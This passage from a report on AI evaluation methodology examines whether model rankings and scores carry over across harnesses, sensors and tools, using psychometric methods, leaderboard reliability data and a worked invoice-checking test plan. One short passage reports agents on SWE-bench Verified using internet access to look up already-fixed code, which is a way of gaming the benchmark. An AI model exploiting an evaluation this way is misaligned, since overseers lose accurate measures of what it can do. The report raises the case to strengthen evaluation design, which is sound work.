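However, users don't all have the same setup. OpenAI still offers an older API, which it recommends against, and many customers write their own harnesses. Even the 38.3% from OpenAI's experiment is not quite a deployment score, because Codex lets a model run code and the experiment apparently did not. Letting a model run code can change its score a great deal. In PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 scored 27.2% when it could only read and search its log, and 38.3% when it could also run Python. It used Python to simulate some games and search for a route, so part of the planning happened outside the network.

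### The boundary of the thing measured

The argument about harnesses rests on a disagreement about what can have an ability. Kristinn Thórisson's research group offers one answer, a theory of tasks that separates the task from whoever performs it. *FraMoTEC*, by Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, presents software for building test tasks this way. In a car race, for example, the car, its sensors and its motors all belong to the task environment, and the evaluator tests only the controller. The evaluator can therefore replace the car or add noise to a sensor without changing the thing under test. The evaluator can also work out what the car can physically do without knowing how clever the controller is.

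If a harness is part of the environment in this sense, GPT-6 Astra was the same controller in two different tasks, so its scores of 62.7% and 99.9% don't conflict.

But the controller view doesn't settle the dispute, because it is unclear where a language model's controller ends. If the controller is only the trained network, the model's stored reasoning is outside it, and the Standard harness just makes the task harder by deleting that reasoning. If the controller also includes the model's current train of thought, the deletion changes the controller being tested. Thorarensen and colleagues want to measure learning as well as performance, and a controller can't learn during a task unless it keeps information from one moment to the next. That supports the second reading and OpenAI's complaint. However, the Standard harness lets a model keep notes, so it removes only one of the model's ways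 of remembering.

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, not to a controller by itself. The context includes the agent's surroundings, its tools and other agents.

Barack and Jaegle explain the idea with a battery, a wire and a socket that together light any bulb someone screws in. No single part or pair of parts can do this, so they conclude that the disposition to light a bulb belongs to the whole circuit. They reject the objection that the battery has the disposition but something is blocking it. They say nothing outside the battery is interfering, so the battery would have to be blocking itself, and they argue that nothing can have a disposition that its own nature prevents from ever showing.

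They make the same argument about agents. An agent's performance drops sharply when it leaves a context that suits it and rises when it enters one, so the disposition can't belong to the agent alone. They conclude that intelligence is tied to particular contexts and tasks, and that no single scale can rank all agents. On this view, we can't say how good Astra is at unfamiliar games without specifying the harness.

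The circuit also suggests, in reply, that context can matter without making comparison impossible. Barack and Jaegle grant that each part has its own dispositions and that the battery's is to produce current. Engineers can measure a battery's voltage and compare it with another's without deciding which lamp it will power. A model might likewise make its own stable contribution across many harnesses, and an evaluator could try to measure it.

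Data can partly settle whether models make a stable contribution. If they do, their ranking should stay much the same from one harness to another. If the ranking changes with every harness, Barack and Jaegle have the better case. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon rank in that order in both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. This is very weak evidence for a stable contribution, because two of the three are versions of the same model and all three score close to the maximum with the adapter.

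## How can data show whether scores from different setups mean the same?

A stable ranking of models across harnesses is only rough evidence that their scores mean the same thing, because it uses only total scores. Results on individual tasks can show changes that the total doesn't, such as a code interpreter making arithmetic problems easier while leaving proofs as hard as before. Educational testers have long used statistical methods to detect such patterns, and researchers have begun to apply related methods to AI agents.

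### Levels of measurement invariance

Psychologists usually test for measurement invariance (equal expected item scores for equal ability) with the factor model:

item score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score at ability zero, which analysts usually place at the average of one group. The loading is how many points each extra unit of ability adds, and the error covers everything else, including luck. An analyst fits the model in both configurations, then requires progressively more of these figures to be equal across them, checking each time whether the fit gets clearly worse. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

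| Level | What must be equal | What an evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which abilities | The structure of the test, but no scores |
| Metric | Loadings | Gaps between models in one configuration with gaps in the other |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Scores from one configuration with scores from the other |
| Strict | Variance of the errors | The precision and spread of the scores as well |

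Suppose the expected score on a set of algebra problems is 40 + 10 × ability in text and 55 + 10 × ability with an interpreter. The loading is 10 in both setups, but the intercept rises from 40 to 55. Two models with abilities 1 and 2 would be expected to score 50 and 60 in text, and 65 and 75 with the interpreter. The gap between the models is 10 points in both setups, so an evaluator can compare gaps across setups. But comparing the stronger model's 60 in text with the weaker model's 65 with the interpreter would rank them in the wrong order.

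If the second formula were 55 + 4 × ability, the loadings would differ too. The models would score 59 and 63 with the interpreter, but the smaller gap wouldn't mean that their abilities had become more alike.

The structure changes if the interpreter makes scores depend on a new ability. Some problems might then depend on programming while others still depend on algebra, so a single number could no longer describe a model in both configurations.

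Scores alone can't establish scalar invariance. In the first example, adding 15 points to every score has the same effect as raising every model's ability by 1.5 units. The analyst needs outside knowledge about the items or the models to tell the two explanations apart.

### A test for single items

Differential item functioning is a difference in an item's difficulty between groups or configurations after the analyst has matched them on ability. A common test for it is logistic regression:

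logit P(correct) = b0 + b1·θ + b2·C + b3·θ·C

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Ability is θ, and C is 0 without the tool and 1 with it. The coefficient b0 sets how easy the item is, and b1 sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If b2 and b3 are both zero, the tool doesn't change the chance of success on the item at any given ability.

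Suppose b0 is 0 and b1 is 1, so a model of average ability (θ = 0) solves the item half the time without the tool. If b2 is 1.1 and b3 is 0, the tool raises that model's success rate from 50% to 75%, and a much weaker model's (θ = −2) from 12% to 29%. The item becomes easier for every model by the same amount on the logit scale. If b3 is −0.5 instead, the weak model's rate rises from 12% to 52%, while a strong model's (θ = 2) rises only from 88% to 89%, so the item distinguishes strong models from weak ones much less well with the tool.

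The test depends on an accurate estimate of θ. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of arithmetic and proof problems, and models working in text solve half of each. An interpreter raises their arithmetic score to 90% and leaves proofs at 50%, so their total rises to 70%. An analyst who matches models on total score will compare them with stronger models that score 70% on both kinds of problem in text. The interpreter will then seem to add 20 points in arithmetic and subtract 20 in proofs, when its true effects are 40 and zero. If the interpreter had helped equally with every problem, the analyst would have found no difference on any item and concluded that the models themselves were better.

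The remedy is to estimate θ only from anchor items, whose difficulty the tool doesn't change. In this example, the proofs could serve as anchors, but the analyst has to know beforehand that the interpreter doesn't help with them. The analyst can't learn this from the responses alone and needs evidence from the items' content or a separate experiment.

An AI evaluator who runs the same models with and without the tool can instead assume that each model's ability stays the same and treat any change in success on an item as the tool's effect on that item. This doesn't work when each company's model runs only in that company's own harness, because the evaluator can't separate differences between models from differences between harnesses.

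### Calculators on a state mathematics test

In *A unified factor-analytic approach to the detection of item and test bias*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2016) looked for such effects in a statewide mathematics test with 34 questions and about 70,000 test-takers. About 8% of the students were allowed to use calculators because they had been diagnosed with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with numbers and arithmetic. These students averaged 13.4 correct answers, while the others averaged 22.9.

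The researchers estimated each item's difficulty and loading separately in each group. They then shifted and stretched the calculator group's scale until the two sets of estimates matched as closely as possible, and looked for items whose estimates still clearly differed. On the common scale, the calculator group's average ability was 1.36 standard deviations lower than the other students'.

The two items that stood out were finding the whole numbers on either side of √14 and calculating 11 × 2 + √25. Students with calculators were about 18 percentage points more likely to get the first right than students without them who had the same estimated ability, and about 15 points more likely to get the second right. A calculator would clearly help with both.

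Across the whole test, however, the differences gave the calculator group an advantage of only about 0.2 points out of 34. The group gained more than 0.4 points on the ten items about numbers, but lost nearly 0.2 on the seven about statistics, which required concepts such as the median and probability. Lee and colleagues saw no obvious way a calculator could have hindered students on the statistics items, and suggested that psychologists study whether dyscalculia makes such concepts harder.

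The main weakness of the data is that all the students with a diagnosis had a calculator and none of the others did, so the figures combine the effects of the calculator and the condition. If dyscalculia makes √14 especially hard, the calculator may have helped these students by more than 18 points.

The usual tests, which check all the items together, gave conflicting results. Requiring equal loadings did not significantly worsen the fit, although the loading of the 11 × 2 + √25 item was 0.18 lower in the calculator group, a large difference by the usual standards. Requiring equal difficulties as well significantly worsened the fit (p < 0.001), but with 70,000 students even a trivial difference can be significant. A common index of fit, which takes the model's simplicity into account, improved slightly. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend checking items one by one. An analyst can let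 a few items differ and keep the rest equal, which psychologists call partial invariance.

They had used all 34 items as anchors, including the suspicious ones. When they let seven items differ between groups and anchored the scale on the other 27, the calculator group's average moved only from −1.36 to −1.32. The choice of anchors mattered little here because the calculator strongly affected only two items. An interpreter could affect most items in a mathematics benchmark, which would make the choice matter a great deal.

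Whether a difference means the item is at fault depends on what the test is meant to measure. Burton and Burton describe science tests that keep some questions requiring mathematics, even though the mathematics makes them unusually hard for some groups, because the tests are meant to cover that mathematics. Likewise, the calculator undermined the item on 11 × 2 + √25 only if the state wanted to test calculation.

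### Calculators on college tests

In studies of calculator use on the SAT, a US college admissions test, the difference in setup did not overlap with a diagnosis. *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Lawrence and Dorans, 1994) compared item difficulty for 46,637 students with calculators and 45,765 without. It found that some items measured quite different skills with a calculator than without one, so they no longer suited the test once calculators were allowed.

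Lawrence and Dorans's second study, of 1,900 students with calculators and 1,860 without, was about equating, which puts scores from different versions of a test on one scale. Testers can give two groups different versions plus a shared set of questions, and use the shared questions to compare the groups' ability. If only one group has calculators for the shared questions, the calculators' help will look like greater ability. They concluded that both groups must answer the shared questions under the same conditions, and described a way to adjust the scores with a special study.

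*Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning* (Bridgeman, 1995) reports a randomised experiment in which students from 275 high schools were given 70 SAT questions and half of the students could use calculators. Calculators helped on some questions, did harm on others and made no difference on the rest. They could also make a question, whether easy or hard, a better or worse measure of mathematical reasoning. Students who routinely used calculators in classroom tests benefited more, so part of the effect came from skill with the tool.

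A later study, *Calculator Access, Use, and Type in Relation to Performance on the SAT* (Scheuneman, Camara and colleagues, 2002), related scores to students' access to calculators, how they used them and which type they had. *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance* (Boyle and Farreras) cites a 73-point difference in favour of calculators from that study, on a scale from 200 to 800. This difference is far too large to attribute to the calculators alone without evidence that the students with and without them were otherwise alike.

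Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations* (Morgan and Stevens, 1991) tested nearly 7,000 students, about half of them with calculators. Calculators substantially improved results on only three of 40 questions written to be solvable without one. For the GRE, a graduate admissions test, *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions* (Bridgeman, Cline and Levin, 2008) estimated that the percentage of correct answers needed adjusting by only about four points on questions likely to be affected, and not at all on most questions.

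The effect of a calculator on scores depends on the questions, so these results give no general figure for it. The effect of moving from paper to screen also depends on the questions. The College Board, which runs the SAT, found comparable mathematics scores in both formats, but reading scores were half a point to a point higher on a computer. Much of that difference came from one type of question, in which students find the part of a passage that best supports their previous answer.

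### Generalizability theory

The tests so far show whether a configuration changes particular items. An evaluator may also want to know how much a ranking of models would change with a different harness or different tasks. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory for questions like this. It divides the variation in scores into parts due to the models, the tasks, the harnesses and their combinations.

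A harness that helps every model equally doesn't change their order, so it causes no error in a ranking. The trouble comes from harnesses that suit some models better than others, from tasks that happen to suit some models, and from chance. When every model attempts the same tasks in the same harnesses, the reliability of the ranking is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × harness)/H + V(model × task)/T + V(residual)/(H × T)]

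V is a variance, H is the number of harnesses and T is the number of tasks. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the average scores they would get across all similar tasks and harnesses.

Suppose the variances on the logit scale are 1 for models, 0.5 for model by harness, 1 for model by task and 3.29 for the residual. The first three figures are invented. The last is π²/3, the chance variation that the logistic model implies.

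| Harnesses | Tasks | Runs per model | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.033) | 0.65 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 / (1 + 0.5) | 0.67 |
| 3 | 33 | 99 | 1 / (1 + 0.167 + 0.030 + 0.033) | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.033) | 0.85 |

With one harness, even unlimited tasks can't raise the reliability above 0.67, because every task repeats the same advantage for the models that the harness suits. Three harnesses give much higher reliability for about the same number of runs. Going from three to ten harnesses adds little, partly because ten tasks are too few to average out the advantage that each task gives some models.

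If the evaluator wants to rank whole systems instead, a harness that suits a model is part of what makes that system good. The differences between harnesses, and between combinations of model and harness, then count as signal. If harnesses have a variance of 0.5 and harness by task has a variance of 1, the reliability with 100 tasks is

(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / [(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) + (1 + 1 + 3.29)/100] = 0.97

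So the same 100 tasks can rank systems almost perfectly and still be a mediocre guide to which model is best.

### Reliability of agent leaderboards

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real data. The study analysed 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 harnesses and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. It also used a smaller collection, the Harbor Index, as a check, bringing the total to 22 benchmarks and 30,859 attempts.

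Most combinations of model, harness and benchmark were missing. Nine models appeared on every benchmark and one harness on eight of the nine, which tied the rest together. The researchers used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with mild prior assumptions and carries the uncertainty from the gaps through to the results. These are their central estimates:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
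|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
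| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Every benchmark ranked systems with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise a benchmark's reliability for ranking models by at most 0.10. Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, already has 300 tasks, and more would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The two benchmarks with the most tasks are among the less reliable ones for ranking models.

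Hardy and colleagues also calculated inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two harnesses agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks. In the notation above, it is

[V(model) + V(model × task)/T] / [V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × harness) + V(residual)/T]

It ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low figure fits the earlier finding that Claude models did better in one web harness and OpenAI models in the other. But the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58, so agreement between the two harnesses could be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

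The harnesses also affected which tasks the models solved. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that individual tasks are more sensitive to the choice of harness than to the choice of model. In Liu and Han's experiment with coding harnesses, however, changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. The leaderboard usually pairs a general-purpose harness with one built for the benchmark, so its harnesses probably differ more than Liu and Han's did.

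The scores themselves are even less reliable than the rankings. A harness that adds ten points to every model's score doesn't change their order, but it can push a model over a fixed threshold, such as one a developer uses to decide whether a model is dangerous.

### The gain from more benchmarks

Combining benchmarks helps if the aim is to rank models across many kinds of agent task. In the analysis of all nine benchmarks, differences between models that held across benchmarks and harnesses had a variance of about 0.61. Differences that depended on the benchmark, the harness or the combination of both had a total variance of about 0.70. For such a ranking, the reliability of scores from one benchmark in one harness is therefore at most about 0.61/(0.61 + 0.70), or 0.46.

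Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, whereas the full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000.

They tested their estimates of model ability against four benchmarks outside the analysis. Average agreement with the outside rankings was 0.79 for the estimates and 0.46 for simple average scores, where 1 means identical rankings. That is encouraging, but each comparison involved only six to 20 models, and the advantage was not statistically conclusive on any of the four benchmarks.

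### Small and related samples

Lee and colleagues had so many students that even negligible differences were statistically significant. AI evaluators usually have so few models that they can miss important differences. For example, if ten independent models' scores in two harnesses have a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. With so few models, failing to find a difference between configurations is poor evidence that they are equivalent.

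Many of the models are also closely related, and Hardy and colleagues count the same network run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Removing any one of the 54 models hardly changed the results, but its close relatives stayed in the data, so this check doesn't show whether the results would hold for a different set of model families.

Harnesses are even scarcer, and two or three per benchmark are too few to estimate precisely how much harnesses vary. In the USACO data, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses, so the figure of 0.38 depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. The harnesses are also not a random sample, because developers often build one specifically for a benchmark.

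Reliability also depends on which models are compared. In the worked example with three harnesses and 33 tasks, halving the spread of the models' abilities cuts their variance from 1 to 0.25 and lowers reliability from 0.81 to 0.52 on the same test. CORE-Bench Hard may rank models well partly because their scores vary more on it than on any other benchmark in the set. Low reliability on another benchmark may mean that the models are close in ability, not that the benchmark is badly made.

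### Floors and ceilings

When scores are near 0% or 100%, a tool that only changes an item's difficulty can seem to change what the item measures. Suppose two AI models solve a problem 50% and 73% of the time in text, and an interpreter makes it easier for both by 3 units on the logit scale, raising their success rates to 95% and 98%. In the straight-line factor model, the narrowing of the gap from 23 points to 3 would appear as a fall in the loading. In the logistic model, the change correctly appears as the same shift for both AI models.

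However, it can't restore the lost information. On 100 such problems, a difference of three points could easily be chance, so the evaluator can no longer tell which model is better. Information is also lost at the bottom of the scale. The Harbor Index draws its 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks, and no system solved any of the tasks from five of them, so those tasks can't rank models in any harness.

### Stable rankings of the wrong ability

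A ranking can be reliable and still reflect the wrong ability. If every harness includes an interpreter, a test of long multiplication becomes a test of writing short programs. Models that program better will rank higher in every harness, so inter-scaffold reliability will be high. The items may even pass every test of invariance between the harnesses, because the factor underlying the scores is programming ability in each one.

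Adding a harness without an interpreter might reveal the change, but not consistently, because scores for different abilities correlate strongly across models. Hardy and colleagues accept that a benchmark can be reliable but invalid, and call for comparing its scores with outside measures of the ability it is meant to test.

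## How should an evaluation test whether an ability carries over to other setups?

An evaluator can rarely tell from scores alone what a new setup changed, so they have to plan how to find out before the first run. Suppose an evaluator compares six models on checking invoices in an accounting program. Each task consists of a short message from a colleague, an invoice and the matching purchase order, and the model has to correct any error in the invoice. In 30 of the 60 tasks, the error is arithmetical, such as a total that doesn't match its lines. In the other 30, it is in the wording, such as a delivery charge on an order that promised free delivery.

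### The claim and the task

The evaluator first writes down the claim and the configurations it covers. Here the claim is that the six models rank in the same order in any harness that operates the program by clicking and typing, with or without a code interpreter, whether the sensor is a screenshot or an accessibility tree. It doesn't cover harnesses that edit the database directly, or imply that 70% in one configuration means the same as 70% in another, which would need stronger evidence. A company that has already chosen its harness needs neither claim and can test the models in that harness.

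The next step is to rewrite the task as the distinctions a system must draw and the effects it must produce. For "Check the invoice", the system must tell whether an invoice agrees with the order, find any wrong field, correct the value in the database and change nothing else. The scoring software can then check the database in the same way, however the system entered the value. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always scoring outputs in the same way, but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union.

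### Checks before the main test

Someone then has to confirm that each task can be solved through each interface. A person can try every task twice, once with only the screenshots and once with only the accessibility tree's text, using the commands the models will have. A script can replay the successful commands in each harness. If the purchase order is a scanned image, the tree won't contain its text, and the evaluator must add the text or drop the task from every configuration. At ten minutes a task, the check takes 20 hours.

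The evaluator next tests access skills by giving each model trivial items that involve no checking, such as changing a quantity from 3 to 4 or recalling an order number after 30 unrelated steps. These items have to be long enough to expose rare errors. A model that clicks correctly 98% of the time gets through 20 clicks without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Ten items with 20 clicks each would produce about four errors, enough to notice the problem.

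The evaluator also needs baselines. For one, the evaluator blanks out the invoice and the order but leaves the program's buttons visible, so the model can still act. Another is an agent that does nothing. If 12 of the 60 invoices contain no error, that agent scores 20%. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

### A plan with 2,160 runs

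The main test uses three harnesses. Harness A only lets a model click and type. Harness B is identical except for an added code interpreter, so any difference between A and B beyond chance comes from that tool. Harness C comes from another developer and has its own rules for shortening the history, retrying and stopping. Every model attempts every task in each harness with each sensor:

6 models × 3 harnesses × 2 sensors × 60 tasks = 2,160 runs

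Crossing everything in this way applies the animal psychologists' systematic variation, and it separates differences between models from differences between harnesses.

| Order | What the models do | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 access items in all six configurations | 360 |
| 2 | 60 tasks with the documents blanked out, in harness A | 360 |
| 3 | 60 tasks in harnesses A and B, with both sensors | 1,440 |
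| 4 | 60 tasks again in one of those configurations | 360 |
| 5 | 60 tasks in harness C, with both sensors | 720 |

Rows 3 and 5 make up the 2,160 runs, and the checks bring the total to 3,240. Without the repeat in row 4, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the harness or from chance.

The evaluator runs the main test in harness C last, after analysing A and B and writing down the expected ranking of the models in C and the expected gaps between them. The access items don't spoil this test because they contain no invoices. If the evaluator changes the prompt or the tasks after seeing the results from C, C no longer counts as held out, and testing a new claim requires a fourth harness.

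The plan can detect broad patterns but not small differences between individual models. Each model attempts 60 tasks per configuration, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A comparison of A and B over all the models and both sensors uses 720 pairs of runs. If the two runs have different outcomes in a fifth of the pairs, the margin of error for the average difference between A and B is about three points, or somewhat more because the pairs reuse the same 60 tasks.

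To compare items and rankings as well as averages, the evaluator can fit an equation in which each term on the right is a number estimated from the runs:

logit P(success) = model + task + configuration + (model × configuration) + (task × configuration)

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, uses only the first two terms to combine its benchmarks, as its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. That is reasonable for models tested in one harness, but it can't show how a second harness would change the results. The full equation is a generalized linear mixed model. The report AI 800-3 from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied this kind of model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods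 and could separate the sources of variation.

### Four possible results

Suppose every model scores about ten points higher with the accessibility tree than with screenshots. Only the configuration term has changed, so the claim about the models' order stands. Raw scores from different sensors still can't go into one ranking, because the tree adds about ten points. The evaluator should next check the access items. If models often missed small buttons in the screenshots, a rerun with larger buttons will show whether missed clicks explain the difference. The evaluator should then test the models in harness C, because an order that holds for two sensors may not hold in another developer's software.

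A change in the ranking is worse for the claim. Suppose one model beats another by 42 tasks to 35 with screenshots but loses by 33 to 40 with the tree, both in harness A. A seven-task difference out of 60 could be chance, so the evaluator should first rerun both models with both sensors, which takes 240 runs. If the reversal persists, the claim about models fails, though the scores still rank the systems. The evaluator could then give both models the contents of the relevant fields directly. If the first model now leads with both sensors, it had trouble finding fields in the tree, and the claim can be restated for models that have passed a test of finding them. If the reversal remains, the evaluator should limit the claim to one sensor.

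In a third case, the interpreter raises the average on the arithmetic tasks from 15 of 30 to 26, while the average on the wording tasks stays at 16. The claim holds for the wording tasks in both harnesses but fails for the total, because the total in harness B depends partly on skill at writing code. The evaluator should report the two groups separately, then rerun the arithmetic tasks with the correct sums supplied in every configuration to test whether the models can use them correctly.

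Reading transcripts also helps, because an agent can use a tool to solve items in ways nobody intended. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so they could install software. The same access let them look up newer versions of the code, in which the bug they were supposed to fix no longer existed.

The most misleading result is agreement between sensors on tasks that can be solved without either. Suppose the models solve 26 of the 30 wording tasks with either sensor, and 24 with the documents blanked out. They may be getting the answers from the messages. If a colleague writes "they've charged us for delivery again", a model can delete the charge without reading the order. This problem doesn't show up in the equation, because every configuration in the main test has a sensor. The results then can't support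 a claim about checking the wording of an order in any configuration, although they may still support the claim about the arithmetic tasks.

The evaluator can test whether models read the documents they are given by writing a twin for each wording task. The twin has the same message, but its customer did agree to pay for delivery, so the right action is to leave the charge alone. A model that relies only on the message will get at most one of the two tasks right. Running the 30 twins with both sensors in harness A takes another 360 runs.

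### Transfer with and without practice

In the 2,160 runs, each model's weights stay fixed and it gets no practice. The runs test whether a model can use its ability through a new interface straight away, which depends on its access skills as well as the ability. If the model first gets ten practice invoices in harness C and may keep notes, the test also measures how quickly it learns an interface. Retraining the model in harness C tests whether training can produce the ability there. A high score may then come from the new training, as it may when fine-tuning is used to reveal a hidden ability.

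As a control, the evaluator can give the same retraining to a similar model that was poor at checking invoices in harness A. If the model that was good in A reaches a high score in C with much less training than the control does, some of what it knew must have carried over.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares transfer to an unseen harness with training in that harness. Starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, its researchers trained one version in a harness called ZeroClaw and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex, using the same tasks and the same recipe. They tested both in all three harnesses on ClawEval, a benchmark for agents:

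| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| In all three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw raised the score by 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, so only a quarter to a third of the gain seems to have carried over. On the logit scale, which allows for scores near zero, the shares are about half for OpenClaw and two thirds for Codex. On either scale, training in Codex itself had a larger effect on the Codex score, raising it from 16.8% to 32.5%. The 16.8% is the right figure for anyone who plans to use the ZeroClaw-trained version as it is, but it badly underestimates what the network could learn to do in Codex.

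The researchers attribute the second version's success to the variety of tools used in its training. But they tested it only in harnesses it had been trained in, so its scores don't show whether that variety prepares a model for a new harness.

Two other studies kept the model's weights fixed when they changed the harness. *Harness-S* (2026) reports a training method for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. When the researchers moved the trained model to Claude Code and OpenClaw without further training, on two benchmarks it still beat models trained by other methods. However, it scored lower in both new harnesses than in its original one. The models' order carried over but their scores didn't, much as in the first of the four results.

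*Orchard* (2026) trained a coding model on 107,000 records of agents working in two harnesses. The model's results fell substantially in Kimi-CLI, a harness absent from the training data. Its score also fell from 64.3% to 51.0% when the harness stayed the same but the tasks changed from SWE-bench Verified to a version with more programming languages. An evaluator who changed both the harness and the tasks at once couldn't have told how much of the drop came from each.

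### Transfer in robotics

To test transfer in a robot, evaluators would freeze the trained policy and replace only the camera or only the arm. A person could confirm that the task is still possible by steering the robot through the new camera. Trivial items, such as touching a marked point, would test access skills.

*HarnessPAI* (2026) did the reverse, changing the model and keeping the robot's body and cameras. Its harness is code for perception, geometry and checking results that surrounds an action model, a network that turns what a robot senses into movements. The researchers developed this code around the action model π0.5, on simulated tasks with household objects. They then replaced π0.5 with DreamZero and changed nothing else. The harness with DreamZero succeeded in 73.4% of trials on one set of altered tasks and 84.4% on another. With π0.5, it reached 96.5% on the benchmark.

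*HarnessPAI* concludes that code generalises where a network's weights do not, and attributes the remaining gap to DreamZero being the weaker model. The gap could also come from code that suits π0.5's particular mistakes, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The harness's ability to perceive and check carried over, so the result is evidence about systems that contain this harness. It is little evidence of whether either action model could work with a new camera or arm.

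*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) proposes that a harness can similarly split an unfamiliar task into pieces that are each familiar to the language model, so the model has less generalising to do. If that is right, success on a new kind of task may be due to the harness as much as the model. The crossed design can test this, because a model that succeeds on the new tasks only in harnesses that split them up depends on the harness.

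### Guidance from official and independent evaluators

CAISI aims mainly to compare models fairly. For most agent tasks in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used one simple harness in which the model acts, sees the result and repeats. It published the token budgets, 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified and a million for two other benchmarks, counting each input token as less than a full token. It also reproduced the developer's results on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly. A crossed design should include the same check for every harness.

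CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and token budgets. Its scores are a sound basis for comparing models in CAISI's own harness, but they can't show whether the models would rank in the same order in another.

NIST is also preparing general guidance. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add repeated runs and deliberate changes to prompts, data formats and the reliability of tools. Running each task five times, as the Princeton researchers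 do, would take 10,800 runs for the invoice plan.

The UK's AI Security Institute wants to know the most a model can do, since underestimating a dangerous ability could be harmful. It therefore treats tools and harnesses as ways to draw out ability. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the institute asks for a baseline, a pilot study and reports of failures as well as successes. It cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have.

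METR (2024) likewise advised giving a model the best available harness and tools, including at least a command line and a way to manage long tasks. The best harness isn't always the one made by the model's developer. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's own harness is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, and so hides recent progress. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them and found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default harnesses, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This comparison comes closer to testing transfer than the other guidance does, but it paired each developer's harness with that developer's model, so it can't show how either model would do in the other company's harness.

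The International Network's guidance leaves agents to other documents, but it has the clearest rule for choosing between the two aims. Evaluators should keep the prompt and settings the same to learn whether a prompt works better for one model than another, but adapt them to the model to learn what it can do. The invoice plan combines these approaches by adapting the interface until a model passes the access items, while keeping everything else constant.

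### What a report must state

Readers can check a claim about transfer only if the evaluator reports:

- the claim, the configurations it covers, and whether it is about the model or the whole system
- the exact version of each model, who ran it, its reasoning effort and any active safeguards
- the prompt, sensors, tools, internet access and limits in each configuration, along with the harness's rules for history, retries and stopping
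- what the prompt tells the model about scoring
- results on the access items and the baselines
- every prompt and setting the evaluator tried, including those it rejected
- any tasks it dropped, with the reason, and whether it had already seen the scores
- the prediction for the held-out configuration and the outcome
- the result of every run on every task, with repeats listed separately.

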